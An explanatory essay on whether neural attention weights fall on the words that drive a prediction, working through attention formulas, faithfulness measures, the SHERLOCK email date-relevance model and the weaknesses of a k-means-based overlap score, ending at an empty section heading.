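# Do attention weights settle on the words that drive a prediction, and how can this be measured?

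## How attention weights work and what localisation means

Many neural networks for text use attention to combine information from different parts of an input. The network gives each part a non-negative number, called a weight, and takes a weighted average of the vectors that represent the parts. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used attention so that a translation system would not have to encode a whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector. The paper's plot of the weights shows that when the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weight for "zone" fell on its English equivalent, "Area", rather than on the two words before it.

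Plots like these encouraged people to treat attention as an explanation. A researcher shades the words of a film review or an email by their weights and takes the darkest ones to be the reason for the network's decision. Experiments are needed to test that inference, and they make sense only once we know what each weight applies to.

### From tokens to a context vector

Text enters a network as a sequence of tokens. Bahdanau and colleagues used whole words, keeping the 30,000 most frequent in each language and replacing all others with a single "unknown" symbol. Most later systems split rare words into fragments, so one word may become two or three tokens. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one for each position in the text.

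A hidden state usually contains information about more than its own token. The encoder in the 2014 translation system has two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a vector from each step to the next. One runs from left to right and the other from right to left, and the hidden state at each position joins their two vectors. In the sentence "Meet me next month", the state at "Meet" can therefore carry information about "month". Bahdanau and colleagues describe each state as covering the whole sentence, with a strong focus on nearby words.

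Attention begins by scoring every hidden state $h_i$ against another vector, the query $q$. In translation the query is the current state of the component that writes the output; in question answering it represents the question; a classifier with a single input text can learn one query and use it for every input. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, write the two common scoring functions in one notation. The additive score, which comes from the 2014 system, is

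$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q),$$

where training sets the vector $v$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The scaled dot-product score is

$$e_i = \frac{h_i \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of entries in each vector. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into attention weights, and the weights produce the context vector $c$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i.$$

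The weights sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. No weight is exactly zero. A token whose score is one unit higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

As an example, we split "Meet me next month" into four tokens, invent a hidden state of four numbers for each, and use the query (2, 1, 0, 0). Since $m = 4$, we divide the dot products by 2.

| Token | Hidden state | Score | Attention weight |
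|---|---|---|---|
| Meet | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| me | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| next | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| month | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 0.58 |

The context vector is (1.37, 0.13, 1.00, 0.66). Suppose the last layer of this toy network estimates the probability that the sender wants a meeting at some later date from only the third number, $c_3$, using the formula $\sigma(4c_3 - 2)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The estimated probability is 0.88.

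### What a transformer adds

The classifier above has one attention distribution, while a transformer computes a separate one for each position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that uses attention instead of recurrence to move information between positions. Every position gets a query, a key and a value vector. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the query as the information a token needs, the key as what a token offers, and the value as the information it actually supplies. The network scores each position's query against every position's key, then uses the resulting weights to average the values.

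The division by a square root matters more here. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the number of entries. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 entries, which gives a standard deviation of 8. When two scores differ by 8, one weight is about 3,000 times the other. They suspected that weights this uneven would leave almost no gradient for training. Dividing the scores by 8, the square root of 64, brings the standard deviation back to 1.

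Each layer runs several such calculations in parallel, each called an attention head. The original encoder has 6 layers of 8 heads, and every head computes a separate distribution for every position, so four tokens produce 192 attention distributions, compared with one in the toy classifier. Quoting "the attention weight on *month*" therefore requires choosing a layer, a head and the position whose distribution is used, or averaging over them.

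In text-generating models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. In a small example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", the last position puts 30.9 percent of its weight on the first token, 44.0 percent on the second and 25.1 percent on itself. About three quarters of what this step collects at "please" therefore comes from the other two words.

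The next layer attends to these mixtures. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the extent of this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018. Using gradients on 408 text samples, they estimated how much each input token contributed to each hidden state. The token at a state's own position contributed a median of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30 percent of positions.

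Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, also found that by the middle layers a hidden state pointed in a substantially different direction from its token's original embedding. They concluded that token-by-token readings of attention in deep layers are unwarranted. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Brunner and colleagues could still identify a position's original token in 93 percent of cases, even in the last layer, by training a simple linear map on the hidden states. A state can remain recognisable as "month" while most of its content comes from other words. This mixing is what matters for explanation, because a large weight on that position is also a large weight on many of those other words.

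### Three questions about a span

A span is a run of neighbouring tokens, such as "next month". A claim that a model "focuses on" that span could answer any of three questions.

Do the weights fall on it? This is the question of localisation, and answering it takes only addition. The attention mass on "next month" in the toy example is 0.21 + 0.58 = 0.79, against 0.50 if all four tokens had equal weights. The comparison with equal weights is needed because a long span collects a good deal of mass by its length alone. (Another measure, the overlap score, counts how many of the highly attended tokens lie inside the span.)

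Does the output depend on the words in it? To find out, someone has to change the words.

To test whether the output depends on the attention weights, the experimenter keeps the words the same, overwrites the weights and recalculates the output. Much of the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions concerns this test.

The toy network's attention weights can be well localised and still make no difference to the prediction. A recurrent encoder that runs in both directions can set the third number of every hidden state to 1 if "month" occurs anywhere in the sentence, and to 0 if it does not. With this encoder, deleting "month" lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, while deleting "next" leaves it at 0.88, though "next" has the second-largest weight. The output therefore depends on only one word of the span. Moving all the weight to "me" in the original sentence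 also leaves the probability at 0.88, because every hidden state holds the same third number. A different query could have put most of the weight on "Meet me", and the prediction would have depended on "month" in the same way.

When an input is long, changing the attention weights may not change the output, for an algebraic reason. Brunner and colleagues point out that each head in BERT combines vectors that span at most 64 dimensions. Once a text has more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than constraints on them, so in general infinitely many other valid sets of weights give exactly the same output.

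An experimenter can also switch off a whole head in a transformer. The heads within a layer compute their results separately, so the experimenter can set one head's output to zero while the others keep running. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that this kind of intervention supports causal claims, whereas looking at weights yields only correlations. However, switching off a head only tests whether the head matters, and it may matter for reasons other than the word with the largest weight.

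### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and it can have either property without the other.

Their illustration is a made-up system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlighted tokens played no part in producing any answer.

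Attention weights can look sensible to people without picking out the words that drive a prediction. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) compares ordinary attention with attention trained to match words that people had marked as relevant. On one dataset, crowd workers judged the trained weights sensible 93.3 percent of the time, against 87.9 percent for the ordinary ones. But someone checking words from most to least attended would have needed about 17 tries to reach the one that most influenced the prediction, which is worse than picking words at random. Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled token embeddings or added noise to the attention scores, and the attention maps still appeared to show linguistic structure.

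Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people do not know what the model relied on, which is why they need an explanation. Human labels have the same limitation. If a person chose the span, the attention mass on it measures agreement with that person, which is a form of plausibility. According to *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation is meant to be plausible or faithful. The claim that certain words drive a prediction requires faithfulness.

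Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simplifies what it explains, so no explanation is likely to be faithful in every case. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. That seems right, but it makes the choice of measure matter more.

### Leave-one-out and the input gradient

Leave-one-out, one of two standard ways to measure a word's effect on a prediction, removes the word, runs the model again and records the change in the output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) gave an early general account of it in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. The score is negative when erasing a word improves the prediction, as happened when they erased "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and ran a sentiment classifier. Jain and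 Wallace instead take half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities, which is always between 0 and 1. For "month" in the toy example, it is 0.76.

The input gradient measures how fast the output moves in response to a much smaller change, a slight shift in a word's embedding. For a class score $f_c$ and an embedding $x_i$, the gradient is $\nabla_{x_i} f_c$, and its length gives one number per word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call this number sensitivity. They distinguish it from saliency, the contribution a word actually made, which can be estimated by multiplying the gradient by the embedding. Both calculations can follow the whole path from input words to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way, where the model may already have combined information from different words. Jain and Wallace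 hold the attention weights fixed when they take gradients, so their version omits any effect a word has by shifting the weights.

Gradients and leave-one-out can disagree about the same word. In the toy network, the presence of "month" works as a switch that a tiny change to the embedding does not flip, so the gradient is zero even though leave-one-out shows a large effect. Real networks seldom contain perfect switches, but their outputs flatten out when a prediction is nearly certain, and this shrinks the gradients. A variant called integrated gradients is meant to avoid this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one.

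Leave-one-out has other problems. If the email mentioned "month" twice, deleting either mention would change nothing, and both would look unimportant. Deleting a word can also leave a fragment that people wouldn't write, such as "Meet me next". Bastings and Filippova warn that when a model's output shifts on such a fragment, the cause may be the oddness of the input rather than the loss of an important word. Jain and Wallace, who rely on both measures, say they are not enough by themselves to interpret a network.

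Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested such methods on cases where the source of a model's answer is known. They gave five language models short passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage placed the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara, so a model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage. They measured how well each method's five highest word scores indicated whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. With contradictory passages, deletion scores removed about 19.8 percent of the uncertainty about the answer's source in half of the combinations of model and dataset, though the results varied a lot. Integrated gradients and the weights of a single attention head in the last layer removed only about 9 percent,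 even though both had scored well on the usual tests of faithfulness.

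## An email scheduling model trained with and without a tagging loss

An email that asks for a meeting often mentions dates that have nothing to do with the meeting. In *To Schedule or not to Schedule*, Patra, Fufa and colleagues (2020) present SHERLOCK, a model that picks out the relevant dates for a Microsoft assistant that schedules meetings by email. They trained the model with and without a tagging loss, an extra training objective that has it label each word as inside or outside a relevant date. With the tagging loss, the attention weights concentrated more on the date under consideration, and the model performed slightly better. Patra and colleagues connect the two findings with an example in which misplaced attention seems to cause an error.

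One example email contains "today", "next week", "Wednesday" and "May". May is a person, and "today" has no bearing on the meeting. The sender wants to meet next week on any day except Wednesday, so the model should keep "next week" and "Wednesday" and discard the other two. A separate set of grammatical rules then identifies Wednesday as a day to avoid.

Microsoft had tried simple rules for the whole task. *Calendar.help* (2017) describes an earlier assistant that people could bring into a conversation at any stage, so a thread might contain several valid times. Its developers wrote rules that used only the latest email in a long thread and chose the time nearest to the assistant's name. These rules found the right meeting time for 39 percent of 994 requests. The developers noted that a learning system would first need many annotated examples, which Patra and colleagues had.

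### From a date expression to a relevance score

In the email "Let's schedule for tomorrow. Next month, I plan on taking up Mr Baskerville's case", only "tomorrow" matters for the meeting. SHERLOCK scores each date expression separately, so we can see how the model handles "next month".

SHERLOCK first uses LUIS, which *ScopeIt* (2020) describes as the language understanding service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, to find the dates in an email. LUIS returns nearly all of them, along with many false candidates such as the name May.

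A small network then encodes the expression separately from the rest of the email. Each word gets an embedding of 50 numbers, plus 128 numbers computed from its letters, which help with unfamiliar words. A recurrent network reads the words in both directions and produces a vector $u$ of 128 numbers for "next month". $u$ contains no information about where the expression appears in the email or which words surround it.

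A second network encodes the whole email. ELMo, a pretrained language model, represents each word in its context with 1,024 numbers. A two-layer recurrent network, again running in both directions, turns these into a hidden state $h_j$ of 128 numbers for each word.

The attention step connects the two encodings. It uses the additive score from the previous section, with the expression's vector $u$ as the query:

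$$e_j = v^\top \tanh(W h_j + b + u).$$

The softmax turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_j$, which give the context vector $c$ as before. Because $u$ is the query, every date expression gets its own attention distribution over the email. Without the tanh function, $u$ would add the same amount to every word's score, the softmax would cancel that amount, and the date expressions "tomorrow" and "next month" would get identical attention distributions.

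Finally, the model joins $u$ to the context vector $c$ and computes the probability that the expression is relevant:

$$s = \sigma(m_u \cdot u + m_c \cdot c + g),$$

where training sets the vectors $m_u$ and $m_c$ and the number $g$. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the model keeps the expression. Patra and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best results on a validation set.

The rest of the email can affect the score only through $c$, so the model relies on attention to use that context. But it can't distinguish between two mentions of "Monday" in the same email, one for the meeting and one for a dentist's appointment. Both mentions have the same $u$, so they get the same attention weights and the same score, whatever the model has learned.

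### The two losses

The main loss penalises wrong relevance scores. With $y_i = 1$ for a relevant expression and $y_i = 0$ for an irrelevant one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log s_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - s_i) \right].$$

The tagging loss uses the same annotations in another form. Every word of a relevant expression gets the tag I-Time, and every other word gets the tag O. In the example, "tomorrow" gets I-Time, while "next" and "month" get O, just like "plan" and "case". A conditional random field (CRF), a standard method for labelling sequences, gives each possible sequence of tags $z$ a total score:

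$$\text{score}(X, z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( P h_j + q \right)_{z_j} + \sum_{j=2}^{n} T_{z_j, z_{j-1}}.$$

The first sum measures how well each tag fits the hidden state at its position. The second measures how well neighbouring tags fit together, so the CRF can learn, for example, that date words tend to come in runs. A softmax over all possible sequences turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct sequence, $\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(z \mid X)$. Training minimises a weighted sum:

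$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma \mathcal{L}_s + (1 - \gamma)\mathcal{L}_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

The tagging loss has more influence than its weight of 0.01 suggests. The training and validation emails average about 104 tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ covers all of them, whereas $\mathcal{L}_s$ covers perhaps three date expressions. If the model started by assigning a probability of 0.5 to every tag and every relevance score, the weighted tagging loss would be about 0.7 and the weighted main loss about 1.9, so the tagging loss would make up roughly a quarter of the total.

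SHERLOCK makes its final prediction from $s$ alone, without using the tags. Patra and colleagues cite as a precedent a summarisation system that does use its tags. In *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018) trained a tagger to mark the words of a news article that belong in its summary, then used the tags to restrict which words the summariser could copy. The summaries scored 35.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, when the tagger and summariser shared an encoder, and 38.3 when the tagger was trained separately. The precedent is therefore a weak argument for sharing an encoder.

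### Results

Patra and colleagues used 44,214 internal emails for training and validation and 4,914 for testing. Precision is the share of returned expressions that are correct, recall is the share of relevant expressions that the system finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| System | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERLOCK with tagging loss | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
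| SHERLOCK without tagging loss | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| HeidelTime | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| SUTime | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| LUIS | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

SUTime and HeidelTime are rule-based systems that, like LUIS, extract dates for any purpose. They don't identify which dates concern a meeting, so SHERLOCK's 19-point lead over HeidelTime mostly shows that the task requires context. It doesn't show that attention is the best way to supply that context, because the paper reports no version of SHERLOCK without attention.

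The tagging loss adds one point of F1. The test set contains 5,233 entities, apparently the dates that annotators marked as times to schedule. If so, the model finds about 100 more of them with the tagging loss than without, and returns roughly 500 wrong expressions either way. Its recall of 0.98 is as high as it can go, since SHERLOCK can only keep or discard what LUIS finds. The paper gives a single figure for each version, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

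The tagging loss improves only recall, yet Patra and colleagues explain its benefit using a false alarm, an error that lowers precision. If the tagging loss lowers the scores of irrelevant dates, it reduces false alarms at a fixed threshold. The best threshold may then fall, which would raise recall by letting through relevant dates that the model previously missed. Comparing the models' precision at equal recall would show whether this happened, but the paper reports results at only one threshold per model.

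Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same emails because the dataset is internal. Microsoft launched Scheduler for Microsoft 365 in June 2021 and retired it in September 2023.

### The error about "next month"

Without the tagging loss, SHERLOCK wrongly classified "next month" as relevant in the Baskerville email. Patra and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split the attention weights into a high and a low group. The high group contained "tomorrow", the full stop and "next month" without the tagging loss, but only "next month" with it.

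They conclude that the first model made the error because it used the hidden state at "tomorrow" when it judged "next month". This is a reasonable hypothesis, since "tomorrow" is relevant and might make its neighbour look relevant too. But they did not test it by deleting "tomorrow" and running the model again, and the attention weights alone can't show whether it is correct.

A rearrangement of the model's last step shows why. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, write a classifier's output as a weighted sum of scores, one for each hidden state. Applied to SHERLOCK, this gives

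$$s = \sigma\Big(g + m_u \cdot u + \sum_j \alpha_j r_j\Big), \qquad r_j = m_c \cdot h_j.$$

The number $r_j$ is the evidence for relevance that the model extracts from the hidden state at word $j$. A word's contribution is its weight times this evidence, so a word with a large weight contributes nothing if $r_j$ is zero. The table below gives two invented sets of $r_j$ values with the same attention weights. Suppose $g + m_u \cdot u$, the part that depends only on the expression, is 0.5 in both cases.

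| Words | Attention weight | Evidence, case A | Evidence, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| next month | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| all others | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that "next month" is relevant | | 0.57 | 0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model makes the same mistake in both cases. In case A, moving the attention weight on "tomorrow" to "next month" lowers the probability to 0.06, so the mistake comes from misplaced attention. In case B, the same change raises the probability slightly, to 0.71. The mistake comes from the hidden state at "next month", which may already contain information from the neighbouring sentence, and from the expression itself, since "next month" is often relevant in other emails. The attention weights that Patra and colleagues describe are consistent with either case.

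To test whether "tomorrow" causes the error, it would be better to change the first sentence to "Let's schedule a call" than to delete the word. Deletion would leave "Let's schedule for. Next month, I plan on...", where "next month" could be mistaken for the proposed time. If the error persisted after the change, "tomorrow" would not be its cause. If it disappeared, a second test could keep the original words and set only the attention weight on "tomorrow" to zero. This would show whether "tomorrow" affected the score through the attention step or through the encoder, which can carry information from "tomorrow" into the hidden state at "next month".

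Comparing the two trained models cannot replace these tests, because the tagging loss changed both the hidden states and the attention weights, and either change could have corrected the error.

### How the tagging loss could sharpen attention

The tagging loss contains no attention weights. The model in *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2018), by contrast, computes word labels and attention weights from the same values, so training the labels trains the weights directly. Patra and colleagues observe that attention became more concentrated in SHERLOCK but do not explain how. The explanation below is an inference from their equations.

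The CRF and the attention step both use the email encoder's hidden states, so the tagging loss can change the states that attention uses. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) gives a similar example from driving. A network that learns only to steer may ignore lane markings, which take up little of the image and are sometimes absent. If it must also predict where the markings are, it has to represent them, and the steering part can then use that information.

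In SHERLOCK, the extra task is to decide whether each word belongs to a relevant date. The encoder can make this easy by storing the answer in the hidden state at the word's own position. Computing the relevance score requires almost exactly the same information. The CRF and the scorer both apply simple linear maps to the hidden states, so information that helps the CRF is also easy for the scorer to use.

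The main loss then has a reason to move the attention weights. One step of gradient descent on a single expression changes the score $e_k$ of word $k$ in proportion to

$$(y - s)\,\alpha_k\,(r_k - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j \alpha_j r_j.$$

Words whose evidence is above the weighted average $\bar r$ gain attention if the expression is relevant, and words with below-average evidence gain attention if it is irrelevant. In case A, where the hidden states already contain the right answers, the formula gives about −1.1 for "tomorrow" and +1.1 for "next month", so training shifts attention to "next month", the correct expression. In case B, the formula gives only −0.09 for "next month", so attention moves slowly away from it.

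This account does not fully explain why the model would attend to an irrelevant expression's own words. The tagging loss gives "next month" the same tag as "plan" and "case", so the hidden states at all these words should count against relevance. Training on an irrelevant expression therefore teaches the model to avoid "tomorrow" but does little to favour "next month" over "plan". Each email has about one relevant expression, so usually only that expression's own words carry strong evidence for relevance, and the model can predict relevance better by learning to attend to them. The same attention parameters serve every expression, so this matching of an expression to its own position could carry over to irrelevant ones. If this is right, the tagging loss should improve localisation more for relevant dates than for irrelevant ones, which researchers could check by measuring the two groups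 separately.

Under this explanation, a large weight on "next month" shows which date the model is evaluating, but the words that decide the outcome may receive almost no attention. The reason to discard that date lies in the words around it, "I plan on taking up Mr Baskerville's case". A well-trained encoder moves this information into the hidden state at "next month", where the attention step collects it. Better localisation could even make the deciding words harder to identify, because less of the weight would fall on them directly.

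Other experiments give little reason to expect that tagging always sharpens attention. Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, trained BERT to predict which words people had marked as the reason for calling a post hateful, then trained it to classify posts. They put no loss on the attention weights. In the version closest to ordinary tagging, the F1 between highly attended words and marked words rose only from 49.7 to 50.3, and a measure of how well the weights ranked marked words above others fell from 77.8 to 73.8. The experiment does not test SHERLOCK's method directly, because Kim and colleagues trained the two tasks one after the other, and the second stage may have undone some of what the model learned in the first.

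Training the attention weights directly seems to work better. On the same collection of posts, *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.651 for a model with a loss on its attention weights, against 0.504 for one that first learned to predict the marked words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which attention losses also beat joint training with a tagger. Kamp and colleagues suggest that either the tagger learns too little from the marked words or the main task uses too little of what the shared parameters have learned.

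## Clustering the weights and counting overlapping tokens

The claim that the tagging loss sharpens SHERLOCK's attention rests on the overlap score, which Patra and colleagues define in an appendix. They take the attention weights that one date expression produces over the whole email, split them into two groups with an algorithm called k-means++, and keep the group with fewer tokens. They assume that this smaller group holds the highest weights. If $K$ is the kept group and $E$ is the set of tokens in the date expression, then

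$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{|K \cap E|}{|K|}.$$

A score of 1 means that every kept token belongs to the expression.

The formula doesn't specify whether tokens match by position or by spelling, which matters when an email mentions "Monday" twice. SHERLOCK computes the same attention weights for both mentions. If those weights were split evenly between the two mentions, the score would be 0.5 when matching by position and 1 when matching by spelling.

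### Two groups and one cut-off

K-means divides numbers into groups to minimise the sum of squared distances between each number and its group's average. For two groups, the usual procedure starts with two centres and assigns every number to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until nothing changes. K-means++ picks both starting centres at random from the data, but favours values far from the first when picking the second.

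Attention weights are single numbers, so they are much easier to cluster than data in general. Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017) note in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* that the best groups on a line are intervals that do not overlap. Splitting the weights into two groups therefore means choosing one cut-off and keeping the tokens on one side of it. A sorted list of $n$ different values has $n - 1$ places to put that cut-off (*Optimal interval clustering*, 2014).

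Image processing has used the same cut-off since the 1970s. Otsu (1979), in *A Threshold Selection Method from Gray-Level Histograms*, wanted to separate objects in a picture, such as a typewritten letter, from their background. For every possible cut-off, Otsu's method computes the between-class variance

$$\sigma_B^2 = \omega_0\, \omega_1 (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2,$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the cut-off, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average brightness levels. The method chooses the cut-off with the largest value. The total variance of the pixels is fixed, and it equals the between-class variance plus the variance within the classes. Maximising the first therefore minimises the second, which is what k-means does. *Otsu method and K-means* proves that the two objectives are equivalent for any number of cut-offs. Barron (2020), in *A Generalization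 of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding*, points out that Otsu's calculation also works on a plain sorted list of values, so it applies directly to attention weights.

Otsu's method tries every cut-off, so it always finds the best one. The usual k-means procedure can stop at a split that another round of reassignment wouldn't improve, even though a better split exists, which is why Grønlund and colleagues call it a heuristic.

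### The score for "next month"

Patra and colleagues don't publish their attention weights, so the table below uses two invented sets. Both reproduce the groups that Patra and colleagues report for "next month" in the Baskerville email, shortened here to its first ten tokens.

| Token | Spread weights | Sharp weights |
|---|---|---|
| Let's | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| schedule | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| for | 0.02 | 0.02 |
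| tomorrow | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| . | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Next | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| month | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| , | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| I | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| plan | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The two largest gaps in the sorted spread weights are between 0.04 and 0.14 and between 0.14 and 0.22. Cutting at the first gap gives a sum of squared distances of 0.0071, and cutting at the second gives 0.0116. The lower sum is better, so the first cut is used and the kept group is "tomorrow . Next month". Two of its four tokens belong to the expression, so the overlap score is 0.50. For the sharp weights, the best cut is between 0.06 and 0.37. It keeps only "Next month", so the score is 2/2 = 1.

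A small change in weights near the cut-off can change the score a lot. If 0.02 of attention shifts from the full stop to "Next" in the spread weights, the full stop falls to 0.12 and "Next" rises to 0.26. The best cut then excludes the full stop, and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while the attention mass on the expression rises only from 0.46 to 0.48.

K-means may also miss this new cut. If it starts with 0.02 and 0.12 as its centres, it puts the full stop in the upper group and computes averages of 0.027 and 0.21. It stops there because the full stop's weight, 0.12, is slightly closer to 0.21 than to 0.027. If it starts with 0.03 and 0.24, it excludes the full stop. The same attention weights can therefore score 0.50 or 0.67 depending on the random start. Trying every cut-off would remove this noise with almost no extra computation.

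### Other measures on the same weights

The overlap score is the precision of the kept group, with tokens in place of date expressions. Precision takes no account of tokens that the selection missed. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that compares the words a model selects with the words people marked as reasons, therefore also uses recall and combines the two in token F1. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either:

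$$\text{recall} = \frac{|K \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|K \cap E|}{|K \cup E|}.$$

*ERASER* counts a selected span as a match if its IoU with a marked span exceeds 0.5. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because one extra token would prevent a match even if it barely changed the meaning.

Unlike these measures, attention mass needs no cut-off. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) applies the same idea to images, dividing the relevance inside the correct region by the total. The paper also uses rank accuracy, which is the share of the $K$ highest values that lie inside the correct region, where $K$ is the size of that region. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fixes the size of the selection in the same way before computing IoU, so that the choice of cut-off cannot change the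 size of the selected set.

One can also lower the cut-off step by step and record precision and recall each time. *ERASER* summarises the resulting curve by the area under it. The area in the table is the average of the precision values at each point where another token of the expression enters the selection.

| Measure | Spread weights | Sharp weights |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score (precision) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
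| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| IoU, clustered group | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IoU, two highest weights | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Attention mass | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The sharp weights score at least as high as the spread ones on every measure, so the choice of measure makes little difference in this example. The sharp weights score below 1 only on attention mass, because 22 percent of the attention goes to other tokens. Attention mass also changes smoothly as attention moves, and it would have been the simplest way to compare SHERLOCK's two versions.

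### Cases where the score misleads

The measures give different results on other attention patterns. The four cases below use the same ten tokens, so equal weights would give "Next month" an attention mass of 0.20.

| Attention pattern | Kept group | Overlap score | Attention mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on "Next", 0.04 on "month", 0.02 on each other token | Next | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Sharp weights, flattened to between 0.091 and 0.131 | Next month | 1.00 | 0.26 |
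| 0.03 on "Next", "month" and the comma, 0.13 on each other token | Next month , | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 on the full stop, 0.16 on "Next", 0.14 on "month", 0.10 on the rest together | . | 0.00 | 0.30 |

In the first case, a model that attends almost entirely to "Next" gets a perfect score even though it gives almost no weight to "month", the word that distinguishes the expression from "next week". Its recall is 0.5 and its token F1 is 0.67.

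The second case starts from the sharp weights and moves each one nine tenths of the way towards 0.10. The attention is now close to uniform, but k-means must still return two groups, and it finds the same two as before. Otsu proposed measuring how cleanly two groups separate by dividing the between-class variance by the total variance. Shifting or rescaling all the values leaves this ratio unchanged, so it stays at 0.99 and does not detect the flattening.

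The third case breaks the assumption that the smaller group holds the highest weights. Most tokens have a weight of 0.13, so the smaller group consists of the three tokens that the model attends to least. Because "Next month" is among them, the score is 0.67. The score can also be 0 even though the expression has high weights, if the high-weight group is the larger one. Neither error can occur when attention is concentrated, because a high-weight group with more than half of an email's $n$ tokens must have an average weight below $2/n$, or about 0.019 for an email of 104 tokens. Keeping the group with the higher average weight would avoid both errors.

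In the fourth case, one irrelevant token raises the cut-off so much that the expression falls below it. "Next month" has 1.5 times the attention it would get from equal weights, yet the score is 0. Such dominant tokens are common in transformers, where full stops and first tokens often get much of the attention.

Real emails are much longer than ten tokens, which exposes a weakness of Otsu's method. Kittler and Illingworth (1985), in *On threshold selection using clustering criteria*, showed that the method fails for certain ratios of object pixels to background pixels. Barron gives an example with two clearly separate groups of very different sizes, in which the method cuts the larger group in half instead of separating the two.

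A date expression makes up very little of an email. In an email of 104 tokens, for example, the two tokens in the expression might each have a weight of 0.036, while the weights of the other 102 rise in equal steps from almost 0 to 0.018. Each token in the expression then has four times the average weight of the others. The best cut still falls in the middle of the other 102 weights, rather than in the wide gap between 0.018 and 0.036, because the squared distances within a group of all 102 would add up to so much. The kept group has 48 tokens, so the overlap score is 2/48, or 0.04. Rank accuracy is 1, because it uses only the two highest weights.

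If the expression's tokens instead have six times the average weight of the others, the best cut separates their weights from the rest. The overlap score then rises from 0.04 to 1, although the expression's share of the attention rises only from 7 to 11 percent. A modest change in attention can therefore cause a large change in the overlap score.

### Chance level and text length

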